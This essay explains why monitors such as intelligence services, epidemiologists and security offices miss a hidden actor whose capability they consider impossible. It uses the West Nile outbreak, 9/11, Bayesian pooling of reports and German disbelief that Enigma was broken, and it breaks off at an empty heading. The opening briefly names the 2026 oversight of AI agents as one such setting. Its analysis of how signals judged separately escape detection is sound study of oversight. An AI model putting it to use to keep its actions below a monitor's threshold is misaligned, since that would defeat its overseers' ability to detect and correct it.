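# Why monitors miss capabilities they do not believe are possible

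## What does it mean to miss a capability?

A monitor is a person, team or program that watches activity and decides what deserves a closer look. Intelligence analysts, fraud examiners, epidemiologists and security programs are all monitors. Monitors sometimes have several pieces of evidence of one hidden actor but explain each piece separately. A hidden actor is a single unrecognized source of several events, and it can be a person, a group, a machine or a fault. Monitors may miss it because they believe that no such actor exists or that it could not do what the evidence suggests. Historians of intelligence have studied this problem since the 1960s. It has also come up in fraud and murder inquiries, in the search for false accounts online and, in 2026, in the oversight of OpenAI's AI agents. Monitors can also make the opposite error and attribute unrelated events to a single actor.

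A small, well-documented case occurred in New York City in the summer of 1999. Crows were dying in Queens, where a veterinarian treated several for an apparent nervous disorder and released the survivors. State officials were investigating bird poisonings in the city's parks, and their wildlife pathologist was finding several causes of death but "no common thread". Meanwhile, Deborah Asnis, an infectious disease specialist at a Queens hospital, had a group of mostly elderly patients with fever, confusion and severe muscle weakness. Doctors first suspected botulism or an inflammation of the nerves. On September 3, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that the patients had St. Louis encephalitis, a mosquito-borne brain infection well known in the United States. By the end of the month, laboratories had traced both outbreaks to West Nile virus, which nobody had found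 in the Western Hemisphere before. Officials confirmed 62 human cases, seven of them fatal.

A city epidemiologist raised a possible connection between the bird deaths and the human illness on September 4, after members of the public kept mentioning dead birds. A few days later Tracey McNamara, a pathologist at the Bronx Zoo, asked the CDC, which told her a link was very unlikely. GAO's *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000), a chronology by Congress's audit agency, reports the CDC's reason, which was that St. Louis encephalitis had not been known to kill the birds that carry it. That was correct, but with birds dying, it could also have been a reason to doubt that the patients had St. Louis encephalitis. Whether a monitor rejects the link or the diagnosis depends on how sure it was of each belief beforehand, and here the alternative diagnosis was a virus from another hemisphere.

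### Where the evidence stops

Evidence of a capability can fail to lead to action at four different points, and the remedies have little in common. After the damage is done, many of these failures look the same because someone had a clue and nothing came of it.

A monitor may miss a capability because nobody collects evidence of it. New York had ended its mosquito surveillance in the late 1980s, so in 1999 the city did not know where mosquitoes were breeding or what diseases they carried. In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, Shmuel Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, describes a "streetlight effect" that makes such gaps last. An intelligence service asks for information about threats it already knows, receives it, and grows more confident in its picture of the threats it faces.

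Monitors can also miss a capability because nobody notices the evidence when it comes in. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor is the classic study. According to a summary by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2025), Wohlstetter blamed a lack of concrete warnings and a failure to tell signals from noise. The volume of reports alone can cause a warning to be overlooked. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, in a stream of at least tens of thousands of threat reports. His testimony appears in *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on the attacks of September 11, 2001.

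In other cases people notice every event, but nobody links them by judging that they come from the same source. The birds and the patients are one example. Another, at first sight, comes from the summer of 2001, when an FBI report in July described possible terrorists' interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and Zacarias Moussaoui was arrested in August.

Finally, people may make the link but do nothing effective about it. In 1998, Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. The officials present understood the danger. The Pentagon could scramble fighters but had no mechanism for getting rules of engagement from the president. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

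A belief that something cannot happen affects linking most directly, so the study of missed capabilities is mainly a study of failures to link. An example counts only if someone had both pieces of evidence and dismissed the connection because it seemed implausible. West Nile qualifies because the CDC knew about both the birds and the patients and gave its reason for separating them. The sabotage of Iran's nuclear program does not clearly meet this test. In January 2010, according to Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day*, international inspectors noticed centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate at an Iranian enrichment plant. Five months later, a security firm in Belarus was troubleshooting computers in Iran that kept crashing and rebooting. The malicious program Stuxnet caused both problems, but the inspectors and the firm had different evidence, which is enough to explain why neither made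 the connection, whatever they thought possible. The two items from 2001 are an intermediate case. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not drawn up a list of signs of an attack using aircraft, so, the 9/11 Commission found, the warning system was not looking for such reports.

Even the West Nile case does not fit entirely in one category. The laboratories began by screening for the common American viruses of this type. The CDC then used a genetic probe too general to distinguish St. Louis encephalitis from its relatives. *Expect the Unexpected* (2000), a minority staff report of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, suggests that the agency thought this probe was good enough because the close relatives had never appeared in the Western Hemisphere. If so, the belief limited what evidence people collected, as well as keeping them from connecting the evidence they had.

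The "failure to link" category may include too many cases. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) reports that the mainstream literature blames analysts' preconceptions more than gaps in collection. Hindsight also encourages this classification, because after the event a signal is "always crystal clear", as Wohlstetter put it. The 9/11 Commission divided the blame differently, among imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Those headings describe what the institutions lacked, and one heading can cover evidence that stopped at several different points.

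### How to weigh a piece of evidence

A base rate is how often something occurs in the population being monitored. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 patients a hospital has treated for brain inflammation had a mosquito-borne virus. The base rate is 1%. A prior is the probability a monitor assigns to an explanation before considering new evidence. For the next patient, 1% is a sensible prior, though a doctor who learns that this patient camps beside a swamp might start at 3%.

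A prior can start from a base rate and move away from it. West Nile's recorded base rate in the Americas was zero, but the prior did not have to be zero, because travelers, migrating birds and stray mosquitoes all cross oceans, and GAO lists all three as possible carriers. St. Louis encephalitis had no recorded case in New York City either, and the whole state had reported only nine in 35 years. Past outbreaks had spread north along the Ohio and Mississippi valleys, with cases reported along the way, but no such cases preceded the 1999 outbreak. However, the CDC knew St. Louis encephalitis extremely well, and 16 of the 23 contributors to the standard book on it were CDC staff. That familiarity may have raised the CDC's prior for the disease higher than the local record justified.

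The likelihood ratio measures what the new evidence adds: how many times more probable that evidence is under one explanation than under another. If 8 in 10 patients with disease A have muscle weakness, and 2 in 10 with disease B, then weakness favors A by a ratio of 4. If the figure is 8 in 10 for both, the ratio is 1, and the symptom cannot help to choose between them however striking it looks. (Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.)

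The antibody test in New York had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for distinguishing St. Louis encephalitis from West Nile. Both are flaviviruses, and antibodies to one flavivirus react in tests for another. A positive result was therefore good evidence against botulism but very weak evidence for one flavivirus over its relatives. The severe muscle weakness was more useful, because past patients with St. Louis encephalitis had not shown it. The dead birds are harder to weigh as evidence than they now seem. As far as anyone knew, West Nile did not generally sicken birds either, so someone who had thought of it in early September would still have had to explain the dead crows. Recent research, however, pointed to a deadlier form of West Nile around the Mediterranean since 1998.

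A false alarm is an alert triggered by harmless activity. How much false alarms matter depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of events that a hidden actor caused. Suppose a hidden actor caused 10 of 10,000 events, and a test detects 9 of those 10 but also flags 1 in 100 harmless events. The test produces about 100 false alarms and 9 real detections, so roughly one alert in 12 is genuine. If the hidden actor had caused 1,000 of the events instead, the same test would produce 90 false alarms and 900 real detections, and ten alerts in 11 would be genuine.

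In 1999, New York investigated many suspected cases of West Nile that turned out to be something else, even though the outbreak was real. City officials investigated 710 suspected cases and officials elsewhere in the state investigated another 229. Only 62 proved to be West Nile, or about one in 15. When the outbreak began, the city unit responsible had about eight people to cover more than 50 reportable diseases. A monitor with so much work and so few staff has a legitimate reason to prefer ordinary explanations.

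### Unable or unwilling

A low prior can rest on the belief that an actor cannot do something or on the belief that it does not want to. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration described several ways Osama bin Laden's organization might hijack an aircraft, including a "suicide hijacking operation". They judged this unlikely because of the group's presumed intentions, since it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners.

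Asking about capability would have been more useful than the judgment about bargaining, which suggested nothing to watch for. In the 9/11 Commission's view, an analysis from the attackers' side would soon have identified their main constraint, which was finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet. They had never had such a person before. A monitor that recognizes this constraint can watch for signs such as suspects training on large jets or shopping for advanced simulators.

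Japan's leaders in 1945 misjudged a capability. Bar writes that they knew of the technology behind the atomic bomb but thought it infeasible and did not expect the Americans to achieve it. Beliefs about capabilities are in principle easier to check than beliefs about intentions, because factories, weapons and skills leave traces. Shapira cites a similar distinction by the political scientist Richard Betts, that warning about technical facts is mostly a problem of collecting information, while warning about political choices is mostly a problem of analysing it. According to Michael Handel, another scholar in Shapira's survey, judgments of intention go wrong because states that suffer a surprise have often been content with the status quo and assumed that the adversary was too.

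A monitor's belief that an actor does not want to do something may rest on an older judgment that the actor could not succeed, since an actor that expects to fail has a reason not to try. If the actor's abilities then grow, the estimate of its intentions also goes out of date, and the monitor may have no separate reason to revisit it.

### Improbable or never thought of

In an old joke, printed in the Marlborough Express as *Well, Anyway, He Did It* (1910), the wife of the dictionary-maker Noah Webster catches him pressing the cook's hand and says that she is surprised. "It's I who am surprised," Webster replies. "You are astonished." Woods, Dekker and colleagues use the joke to explain fundamental surprise, an idea from Zvi Lanir's 1983 study of Israeli intelligence. The wife's surprise is fundamental because she had to revise her idea of her husband, while Webster knew he might be caught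 and only misjudged when.

In Bar's restatement, a situational surprise comes from a known threat that a service considered improbable in the circumstances or at that time, while a fundamental surprise is a scenario it never considered possible. In the situational case, the service assigned the threat a low prior. In the fundamental case, if nobody has thought of the explanation, there is effectively no prior, and evidence cannot raise the explanation's probability.

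The distinction between situational and fundamental surprise is hard to apply. Bar calls the 1973 attack on Israel situational, because the Egyptian and Syrian armies were the main targets of Israeli intelligence. Shapira notes that Lanir called the same attack fundamental, because it broke Israel's picture of its own strength. Bar classifies a surprise by whether intelligence was already looking for the threat, and Lanir by how much of the victim's worldview had to change. Bar suggests that September 11 may count as fundamental by his test, because US intelligence requirements did not include hijacked airliners used as weapons. That answer is awkward, because one office may have considered a possibility that another left out. The Commission found that this one was "imaginable, and imagined". Military planners had even sketched an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but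 dropped it, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

People sometimes think of an explanation and rule it out. This state falls between "improbable" and "never thought of", and Bar's two categories do not clearly distinguish it. Japan's view of the bomb is an example. West Nile looks like another, since virologists had known of the virus since 1937 and understood that the antibody test could not exclude it. "They did not believe it was possible" usually means something like this. It differs from a small prior because people who have ruled out an explanation do not let any test result count in its favor.

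Some explanations are on nobody's list. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) sets out Lanir's criteria for distinguishing fundamental surprises from situational ones. A fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work. Nobody can say beforehand what to be alert for, and learning from it afterwards is hard. Advance information would have averted a situational surprise, but in a fundamental surprise that information is itself the shock. Wears and Webb conclude that an organization facing a fundamental surprise can respond and learn but cannot anticipate or monitor. Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) similarly expect data analytics to cope only with situational surprises.

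This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Asnis did not need to think of West Nile to see that something was wrong. The hospital normally drew two or three spinal fluid samples a year to test for encephalitis or meningitis, and now it was drawing many more. A monitor can notice a departure from the base rate without being able to explain it. Linking that departure to dying crows is much harder without some idea of what could cause both.

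Wears and Webb's case, a computer failure at a large teaching hospital, shows how people can keep an ordinary explanation even after a stranger one is discovered. A network component broke and the system went down for 67 hours. Staff replaced the part, but the system would not restart, partly because a second component had broken. The other cause was an abandoned project from some years earlier, which had left behind unknown modules and changed the permissions on the start-up files so that nobody in the IT department could correct them. It took about 36 hours to find the full explanation, and by then people had accepted that the cause was a hardware fault. That explanation was correct but incomplete, and managers without technical training could follow it. The IT department tightened its rules on undocumented changes by outside contractors and began to assume that its knowledge of its own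 system was incomplete, but little of that lesson spread to the rest of the hospital.

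## How does a low prior keep pieces of evidence apart?

A low prior alone does not stop a monitor from finding a hidden actor. The lasting harm comes when the monitor also judges each piece of evidence separately and then throws it away. The reason is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4. In this form Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, is one multiplication:

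new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Turing wrote *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (published 2015) during the Second World War. It illustrates the rule with mortality figures that he calls "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four men who die of other causes, so the likelihood ratio is 8 to 3. Knowing that a man died in bed therefore raises the odds of heart failure to 2 to 3. Turing then adds that the man's father died of heart failure (a ratio of 2.4) and that his bedroom was on the ground floor (a ratio of 10). Together the three facts give odds of 16 to 1, although the strongest alone would give only 5 to 2.

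### Six signal failures

Suppose a railway has six signal failures in a year, and the repair crews find no damage at any of them. The cause could be six separate faults, or one intruder who reaches the signals through the control network, which the railway's engineers consider practically impossible. Such an intruder would never leave damage, while one ordinary failure in ten leaves none, so each report multiplies the odds of an intruder by 10. The security office opens a file and assigns someone to it when those odds reach 1 to 100.

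The engineers set the prior odds of an intruder at 1 to 1,000,000. The first report raises them to 1 to 100,000, which is still a thousand times too low to open a file, so the clerk records a fault and closes the report. When another arrives two months later, the clerk starts again from 1 to 1,000,000, because the engineers have not changed the prior, and closes that one too. The same happens with the other four. Each report multiplies the odds by 10, so all six together would multiply them by 1,000,000 and bring them to 1 to 1. By the office's own figures, an intruder is now as likely as not, but nobody is looking for one because the clerk assessed each report separately.

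If the office had carried the odds forward from each report to the next, it would have opened a file after the fourth report. If the engineers had set the prior odds at 1 to 1,000, the first report would have been enough to open a file, so judging the reports separately would have done no harm.

| Prior odds of an intruder | Odds after one report | Reports judged separately | Reports pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
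| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 100 | File opens at the 1st report | File opens at the 1st report |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1,000 | Never opens | Opens at the 2nd |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 100,000 | Never opens | Opens at the 4th |
| 1 to 1,000,000,000 | 1 to 100,000,000 | Never opens | Opens at the 7th |
| Zero | Zero | Never opens | Never opens |

An office that pools its reports needs one more report to make up for a prior ten times lower. An office that judges each report separately will reject every report of this strength once the prior falls below 1 to 1,000. If the engineers had put the odds at 1 to 1,001, sixty such reports would have done no more to convince that office than six.

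Turing measured evidence in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which multiplying the odds by ten adds 10, so pieces of evidence can be added together. On this scale the railway starts at −60, each report adds 10, and the railway opens a file at −20. If it judges each report separately, it starts again from −60 every time.

### What closing a report destroys

Few monitors forget as completely as this clerk, and someone in the office would probably remember the previous failure. But memory may not be enough, for a reason Jervis (1968) gives in *Hypotheses on Misperception*. He proposes that decision-makers fit contradictory information into their existing picture of another country more easily when it arrives bit by bit than when it arrives all at once. Each small conflict can go unnoticed, seem unimportant, or require only an exception to the rule. The contradiction is much clearer when the same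 information arrives together. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for the CIA's analysts, adds that someone who has followed a problem from its unclear beginnings is at a disadvantage compared with a policymaker who first sees it later, when more information is available.

Jervis and Heuer describe a psychological tendency, but the railway's clerk can go wrong without any bias. Each of the six calculations is correct. The office's error is to keep only the verdict ("fault") and not the evidence. The verdict is not evidence against an intruder, because with that prior the clerk would have closed the report whether an intruder existed or not. But it looks like a solved case in the records. Anyone who later uses those records to estimate how often intruders cause signal failures will find six failures and six faults, and may lower the prior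 further.

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models a person who makes a similar mistake. The world is in state A or state B, and the person receives signals that clearly favor A, clearly favor B or are ambiguous. The person interprets each ambiguous signal as support for whichever state seems more likely at the time, then remembers only the interpretation. In the paper's worked example, A is true and a clear signal favors the correct state by 2 to 1. The person receives three clear signals for A, two for B and five ambiguous ones. Someone who begins 75% sure of A counts all five ambiguous signals for A and finishes more than 99% sure of it. Someone who begins 25% sure of A counts the same five for B and finishes about 2% sure of A. A person who remembered the ambiguous signals as ambiguous would eventually reach the truth from either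 starting point.

In an online experiment from the same work, more than 600 people read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. Their earlier opinions predicted how they interpreted the summaries, and on at least one of the topics more than half of them moved further from the average opinion. This fits the model but does not prove that anyone reasoned badly, since Fryer and colleagues concede that people may hold wider beliefs that would justify the change.

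Even a running total can lose evidence, because some evidence exists only in the comparison between reports. Turing imagines three messages from a new type of coded traffic, each with V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th. He wants to know whether the cipher has a rule that puts them there, and guesses the prior at 1 in 5,000,000. A particular pair of letters appears in those places by chance once in 676 times, so each message multiplies the odds by 676, and after three messages the odds favor the rule by about 60 to 1. But a clerk who looked at one message and filed it would have had nothing to write down, because every message has some pair of letters in those places and V and G are no more unusual than any other pair.

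Courts face the same problem with witnesses. A witness who tells a strange story that would clear the defendant may be lying. If another witness independently tells the same strange story, lying becomes a poor explanation, since two liars would probably have invented different stories. Together, the two testimonies can therefore be stronger evidence than the sum of what each provides alone. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, recommends working out a single likelihood ratio for both testimonies at once, and points out that probability theory doesn't require assessing evidence item by item. For the railway, this means keeping the reports themselves, including details with no obvious use. If two signals went dark at exactly 3:17 in the morning, the times become meaningful only when someone compares the two reports.

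### A prior of zero

A monitor that pools its evidence can overcome any prior above zero if enough good evidence arrives, but it can't overcome a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* therefore advises against giving an event a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic can settle the matter. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this advice "Cromwell's rule" after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley suggests that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable". Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that zero is infinitely far down on a logarithmic scale, so only infinitely strong evidence could move anyone from an ordinary prior to zero, or back again.

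*musicians drunks and oliver cromwell* (Cook, 2008) compares a musician who claims a special ability with a drunk who claims he can predict coin flips. If both pass their tests, both claims become more credible, though the musician's is still the more credible of the two. But if someone starts out certain that the drunk's claim is impossible, no number of correct predictions will change their mind.

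An office that judges each report separately will close every one, whether its prior for an intruder is zero or one in a million. The engineers may sincerely say that they would never call an intruder impossible, but nobody, perhaps not even the engineers, can tell from how the office acts whether their prior is above zero.

Most zeros probably arise by omission, as when a form has no box for an explanation or a program deletes a type of alert before anything counts it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes works through such an omission in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his textbook on probability. In his example, ten of a factory's eleven machines make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. An inspector takes a box from an unknown machine, tests fifty widgets and finds every one defective. An inspector who allows for only those two rates must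 conclude with near-total certainty that the box came from the worse machine, even though no sensible person would believe that this machine had made fifty defective widgets in a row.

Jaynes corrects the calculation by adding a third explanation, that the machine is broken and 99% of its widgets are defective. He gives it a prior of one in a million, the same as the railway's intruder. For the first few bad widgets this makes no visible difference, and the worse machine becomes more probable as before. Its probability peaks at the seventh bad widget and then falls. At the eleventh, the broken machine becomes more likely than not. Jaynes compares such an explanation to a fire extinguisher, which does nothing until someone needs it. An inspector who stopped at the sixth widget would have settled on the worse machine, at odds of about 6 to 1, and never seen the answer change.

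A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, so the ratio for the same piece of evidence can change when the alternative changes. In the widget example, each bad widget at first multiplies the odds of the broken machine by about six, because the main alternative is an ordinary machine that makes one defective widget in six. Later the main alternative is the worse machine, and each bad widget multiplies the odds by only about three. The railway's figure of 10 to 1 likewise depends on what else could have produced the reports.

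### When the evidence helps a rival more

Gloria Stewart took part in card-guessing experiments that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954. She had a one in five chance of naming each card correctly by luck, so in 37,100 attempts she should have got about 7,420 right, give or take 77. She got 9,410. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the same textbook, Jaynes calculates that if luck and telepathy are the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy after the experiment begins with more than a hundred nines, unless its prior is extraordinarily small.

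Jaynes did not believe that Mrs Stewart had extrasensory perception. He put his prior for it at one in ten billion. Her 9,410 correct answers would easily overcome that prior, but he could think of perhaps a hundred other explanations for them. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, Mrs Stewart might have used a little mirror, the experimenters might have left out her bad days, or somebody might have made the whole thing up. Jaynes calls all of these deception, whether or not anyone intended it. Deception could produce the result just as easily as telepathy could, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the result cannot change which is more probable.

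Telepathy had a prior of 1 in 10 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that deception of some kind had a prior of 1 in 10,000. Deception is then a million times more likely than telepathy both before and after the experiment. The experiment eliminates luck as an explanation, so the probability of deception rises to near certainty, while that of telepathy rises only to 1 in a million and stays there however many more cards Mrs Stewart guesses correctly. A higher score would only strengthen the case for deception. According to Jaynes, later evidence also supported deception.

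Disbelief of this kind can be rational even when its target is telling the truth. Jaynes learned this when he and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, developed a better method for analyzing signals. He thought colleagues would have believed a claimed improvement of 50% at once, but the real improvement was many times larger, and they found it easier to suppose that the two were charlatans. More results of the same sort from the same two people might not have helped much. Giving away the computer programs did help, because it let doubters try the method on data they chose themselves, and a charlatan would have had great trouble producing evidence of that kind.

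### Reports that share a cause

The railway's calculation assumed that its reports were independent. Suppose that the railway had introduced a new repair form that year, with "no damage found" already ticked. The six failures would then be unrelated, but the reports would all look alike. Suppose this explanation, or a similarly mundane one, has a prior of 1 in 1,000. It predicts six reports of no damage as well as the intruder does, and its prior is a thousand times higher. The six reports now leave the odds of an intruder at about 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 1. A hundred more reports would not improve those odds, but a phone call to the repair crews might settle the question in an afternoon.

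The failures in the example need not affect one another. Jaynes uses apples and peaches to distinguish causal independence from logical independence. Neither crop influences the other, but news of a bad apple harvest is a reason to expect fewer peaches. A monitor that checks only whether one event could have caused another will miss this logical connection. It would do better to check whether, if every event were harmless, learning of one would make the next report less surprising.

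In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) use police line-ups to calculate how little shared error it takes to undermine a large body of evidence. They start from even odds of guilt and assume, based on published experiments, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then allow a small chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, in which case every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt is highest with five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three.

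These figures depend on the harsh assumption that a biased line-up contains no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues note in a parallel example that if a faulty test keeps even a little accuracy, the probability falls for a while and then rises again as results accumulate. When a monitor pools similar reports, the first few are likely to be worth much more than the rest, so ten reports from ten different kinds of source are better evidence than ten through the same channel.

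### Paying for the search

Pooling also assumes that nobody chose the reports because they looked suspicious. The railway counted all six of its failures. Suppose instead that it had 1,000 failures, and an analyst picked out six that fit an intruder. One ordinary failure in ten leaves no damage, so about 100 of the reports would show no damage even without an intruder. The analyst could form about 1.2 billion different groups of six from those 100 reports, and each group, shown to the head of security on its own, would appear to favor an intruder by a million to one.

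The analyst has to correct for having had so many groups to choose from, and one way is to divide the prior among them. If the intruder caused exactly six of the failures and might have caused any six, the prior for a particular group is one in a million divided by 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. For that group to reach even odds, each of its reports would need a likelihood ratio of about 3,300 instead of 10. The analyst can also test for any intruder at all by averaging the likelihood ratio over every possible group. With 100 ordinary failures in 1,000, the average is about 0.9, so they are not evidence of an intruder. Six more failures caused by an intruder would raise it only to about 1.25, which is still very weak evidence, so pooling the reports would not reveal the interference.

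Turing's prior of 1 in 5,000,000 already includes a reduction of this kind. He started with a 1 in 500 chance, which he called "a complete guess", that the cipher had a rule fixing two neighboring letters somewhere after the tenth. He then divided by 15 for the position and by 676 for the choice of letters. Without those two divisions, the odds for the rule after the three messages would have come out at about 600,000 to 1 instead of 60 to 1. He also warned that the calculation left out other possibilities, such as a rule that lasted only for a day, and that there might always be "other theories not yet suggested".

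A monitor can reduce the computation a search takes by limiting in advance which groups of failures it considers. Suppose an intruder could work from only one of the railway's fifty control centers, each of which handles 20 of the 1,000 failures. The number of groups to consider then drops from 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> to about two million, and the likelihood ratio needed for each report drops from 3,300 to about 110. Record linkage, the matching of entries that refer to the same person, relies on similar narrowing.

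The total must also include the evidence against a hidden actor. In Jaynes's factory example, one good widget counts more against the broken-machine explanation than two bad widgets count for it. He also asks readers to show that a zealot who counts every result has almost no chance of reaching a chosen false conclusion just by testing until the results support it. A monitor that keeps only the suspicious reports loses this protection and will eventually open an investigation into almost anything.

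### When closing the report is right

The clerk was right not to investigate the first signal failure. Opening a file at odds of 1 to 100 makes sense if missing an intruder would be about a hundred times as bad for the railway as a wasted investigation. At 1 to 100,000, the investigation would almost certainly have been a waste. As Jaynes points out, probability theory alone can't determine what odds justify an investigation, because that depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do and the effort further tests would take. Whether to keep the report is a separate decision, and keeping it usually takes much less effort than investigating.

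*Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (2013), an earlier version of Fryer, Harms and Jackson's work, shows that storing only the interpretation of each signal loses information but is the best policy for someone who cares little enough about the future. A signalman deciding whether to stop the next train is nearly in that position, but the security office's purpose is to notice things that develop over months.

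Keeping reports takes staff time as well as space, because somebody has to compare them. The understaffed New York City unit that faced West Nile could not have compared every report with every other. Such a unit can reasonably dismiss each report separately when a hidden actor could do little harm, or when more reports of the same type could never distinguish a hidden actor from a more likely explanation. Dismissal is hardest to defend when the possible harm is great, the reports come from independent sources, and a handful of them would be enough to cross the threshold.

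Meteorites are a hard case for any such rule. When the mathematician Laplace was young, educated people dismissed accounts of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. The accounts were rare, and the idea seemed preposterous to anyone who knew mechanics. Each account alone was probably easier to explain as a mistake or a tall story, and since tall stories spread, even a large collection of accounts might not have made falling stones the more likely explanation. Then in 1803 stones fell at Laigle in France and left fragments that Biot and other French scientists could examine. Laplace was among those who changed their minds.

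## What happened when intelligence services judged a capability impossible?

In August 1943 the German navy received a report that the Americans were reading its orders to its submarines. The report was correct, but the navy's security officers replied that continuous reading was impossible. British scientists made a similar judgment about a rocket, American admirals about a torpedo, and Israeli intelligence officers about a plan of attack. Disbelief did more harm in some of these four cases than in others, and in the British case the government acted despite its chief skeptic.

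### The Enigma cipher

The Enigma was a cipher machine that replaced each letter of a message using rotating wheels and a plugboard. The receiver needed another machine set to the same daily key to read the message. The naval version allowed 336 arrangements of the wheels and about 140 trillion arrangements of the plugs, and German specialists did not believe that an enemy could work through so many. *Delusions of Intelligence*, Ratcliff's history of codebreaking on both sides, describes numerous wartime inquiries that concluded the machine was secure and blamed leaks on every other possible source.

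The Germans had evidence against this belief almost from the start. After conquering Poland in 1939, they found deciphered German messages among captured Polish papers. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, since declassified by the U.S. National Security Agency, explains why the discovery changed so little. The Polish officers whom the Germans questioned were too senior to know how the method worked, and the young mathematicians who did know had escaped or went unquestioned. The Germans then checked the machine themselves and found a weakness in how operators sent the setting for each message. They reasoned that exploiting it would take either a special deciphering machine or a long run on punched-card equipment, and doubted that the Poles had carried out "so great a task". The Poles had in fact built special deciphering machines. In 1940 the Germans corrected the weakness, increased the number of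 plugs and ended the inquiry.

Early in 1943, Allied convoys were avoiding the U-boats with suspicious success. Two officers on the staff of Karl Dönitz, the U-boats' commander, listed everything the Allies could have learned from radio bearings, sightings, radar and attacks on ships. They compared the list with Allied reports of U-boat positions, which German codebreakers had intercepted. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, they concluded that these sources could explain what the Allies knew, except in one or two instances. An investigation of the whole staff found no traitor.

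Unlike the railway's clerk, these officers put all the evidence together, but they still reached the wrong answer. Radar and direction finding (locating a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several places) could explain most of the evidence about as well as codebreaking could. The Allies did use both to sink U-boats, so the explanation was partly true. Only the instances that radar and direction finding could not explain counted strongly for codebreaking, and there were too few of them to overcome the officers' very low prior.

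The evidence grew stronger that August, when for several days Allied forces turned up at every place where U-boats had arranged to meet. On August 10, the Germans received a message through Switzerland in which a source in the U.S. Navy Department reported that the Americans had been deciphering the U-boats' orders for several months and were reading all of them. According to *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of a U.S. Navy history, the naval staff called this "very improbable" in its war diary but recorded that a careful check was under way.

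Radar could explain why aircraft appeared at a meeting point in mid-ocean, but not why someone in Washington said that the Americans were reading the orders. The source might have been passing on gossip or planting a lie, but that would not explain the aircraft. Together, the two items should have counted as much stronger evidence against radar than either did alone.

The navy preferred the explanation that the enemy might have recovered cipher papers from a sunken U-boat, so its security department ordered the fleet to alter the current settings with a keyword, "Andromeda". Chris Intel Corner's *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department of the Navy* (2014) quotes a wartime study showing that such a keyword achieved little, because it moved the wheels and plugs of the printed key by only a few places. An enemy who had captured the key and realized what had happened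 would have had 8 wheel orders and 26 sets of plugs to try. That was far less work than finding an unknown key, which the Allies were doing regularly.

In the spring of 1944, Allied ships sank two German supply tankers within a month in the Indian Ocean. A U-boat captain who saw the second one sink radioed that someone was presumably betraying the supply meetings systematically. American codebreakers later examined the record as the Germans might have seen it, and found that U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of 48 major meetings between September 1943 and March 1944. In the Atlantic that was only weak evidence of codebreaking, because the Germans believed that Allied patrols were everywhere. But a chance encounter in the southern Indian Ocean was hard to believe, and this time the Germans were seriously alarmed. Within 48 hours the navy was sending out special cipher settings based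 on the names and service numbers of crew members, which was again a defense against captured papers. An inquiry then found that the Allies could have located the ships by direction finding and analysis of radio traffic.

Another incident that March shows how hard it was to tell the two explanations apart. German codebreakers intercepted an American estimate of U-843's position. The U-boat command asked the boat's captain, Herwartz, where he had been at that hour and whether anyone had seen him. The estimate was very accurate, and Herwartz knew of no sighting that could explain it. The Americans had taken it from a message in which he gave his own position. But the Allies could also have located the boat by taking bearings on the same transmission, so the estimate's accuracy did little to show whether they had read the message.

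Nobody on the German side proved that Enigma could be broken until the navy gave the problem to an officer with no stake in the earlier judgment that it was secure. In July 1944 it assigned Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein, who knew nothing about the machine when he started. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, report that within six months he had found an attack that needed only 25 letters of guessed text. The navy ordered changes to the wheels, but too late to matter. Heinz Bonatz, the former head of naval radio intelligence, still maintained in 1970 that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. Ratcliff dates the general German change of mind to 1974, when a British book revealed that they had.

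### What else went wrong with Enigma

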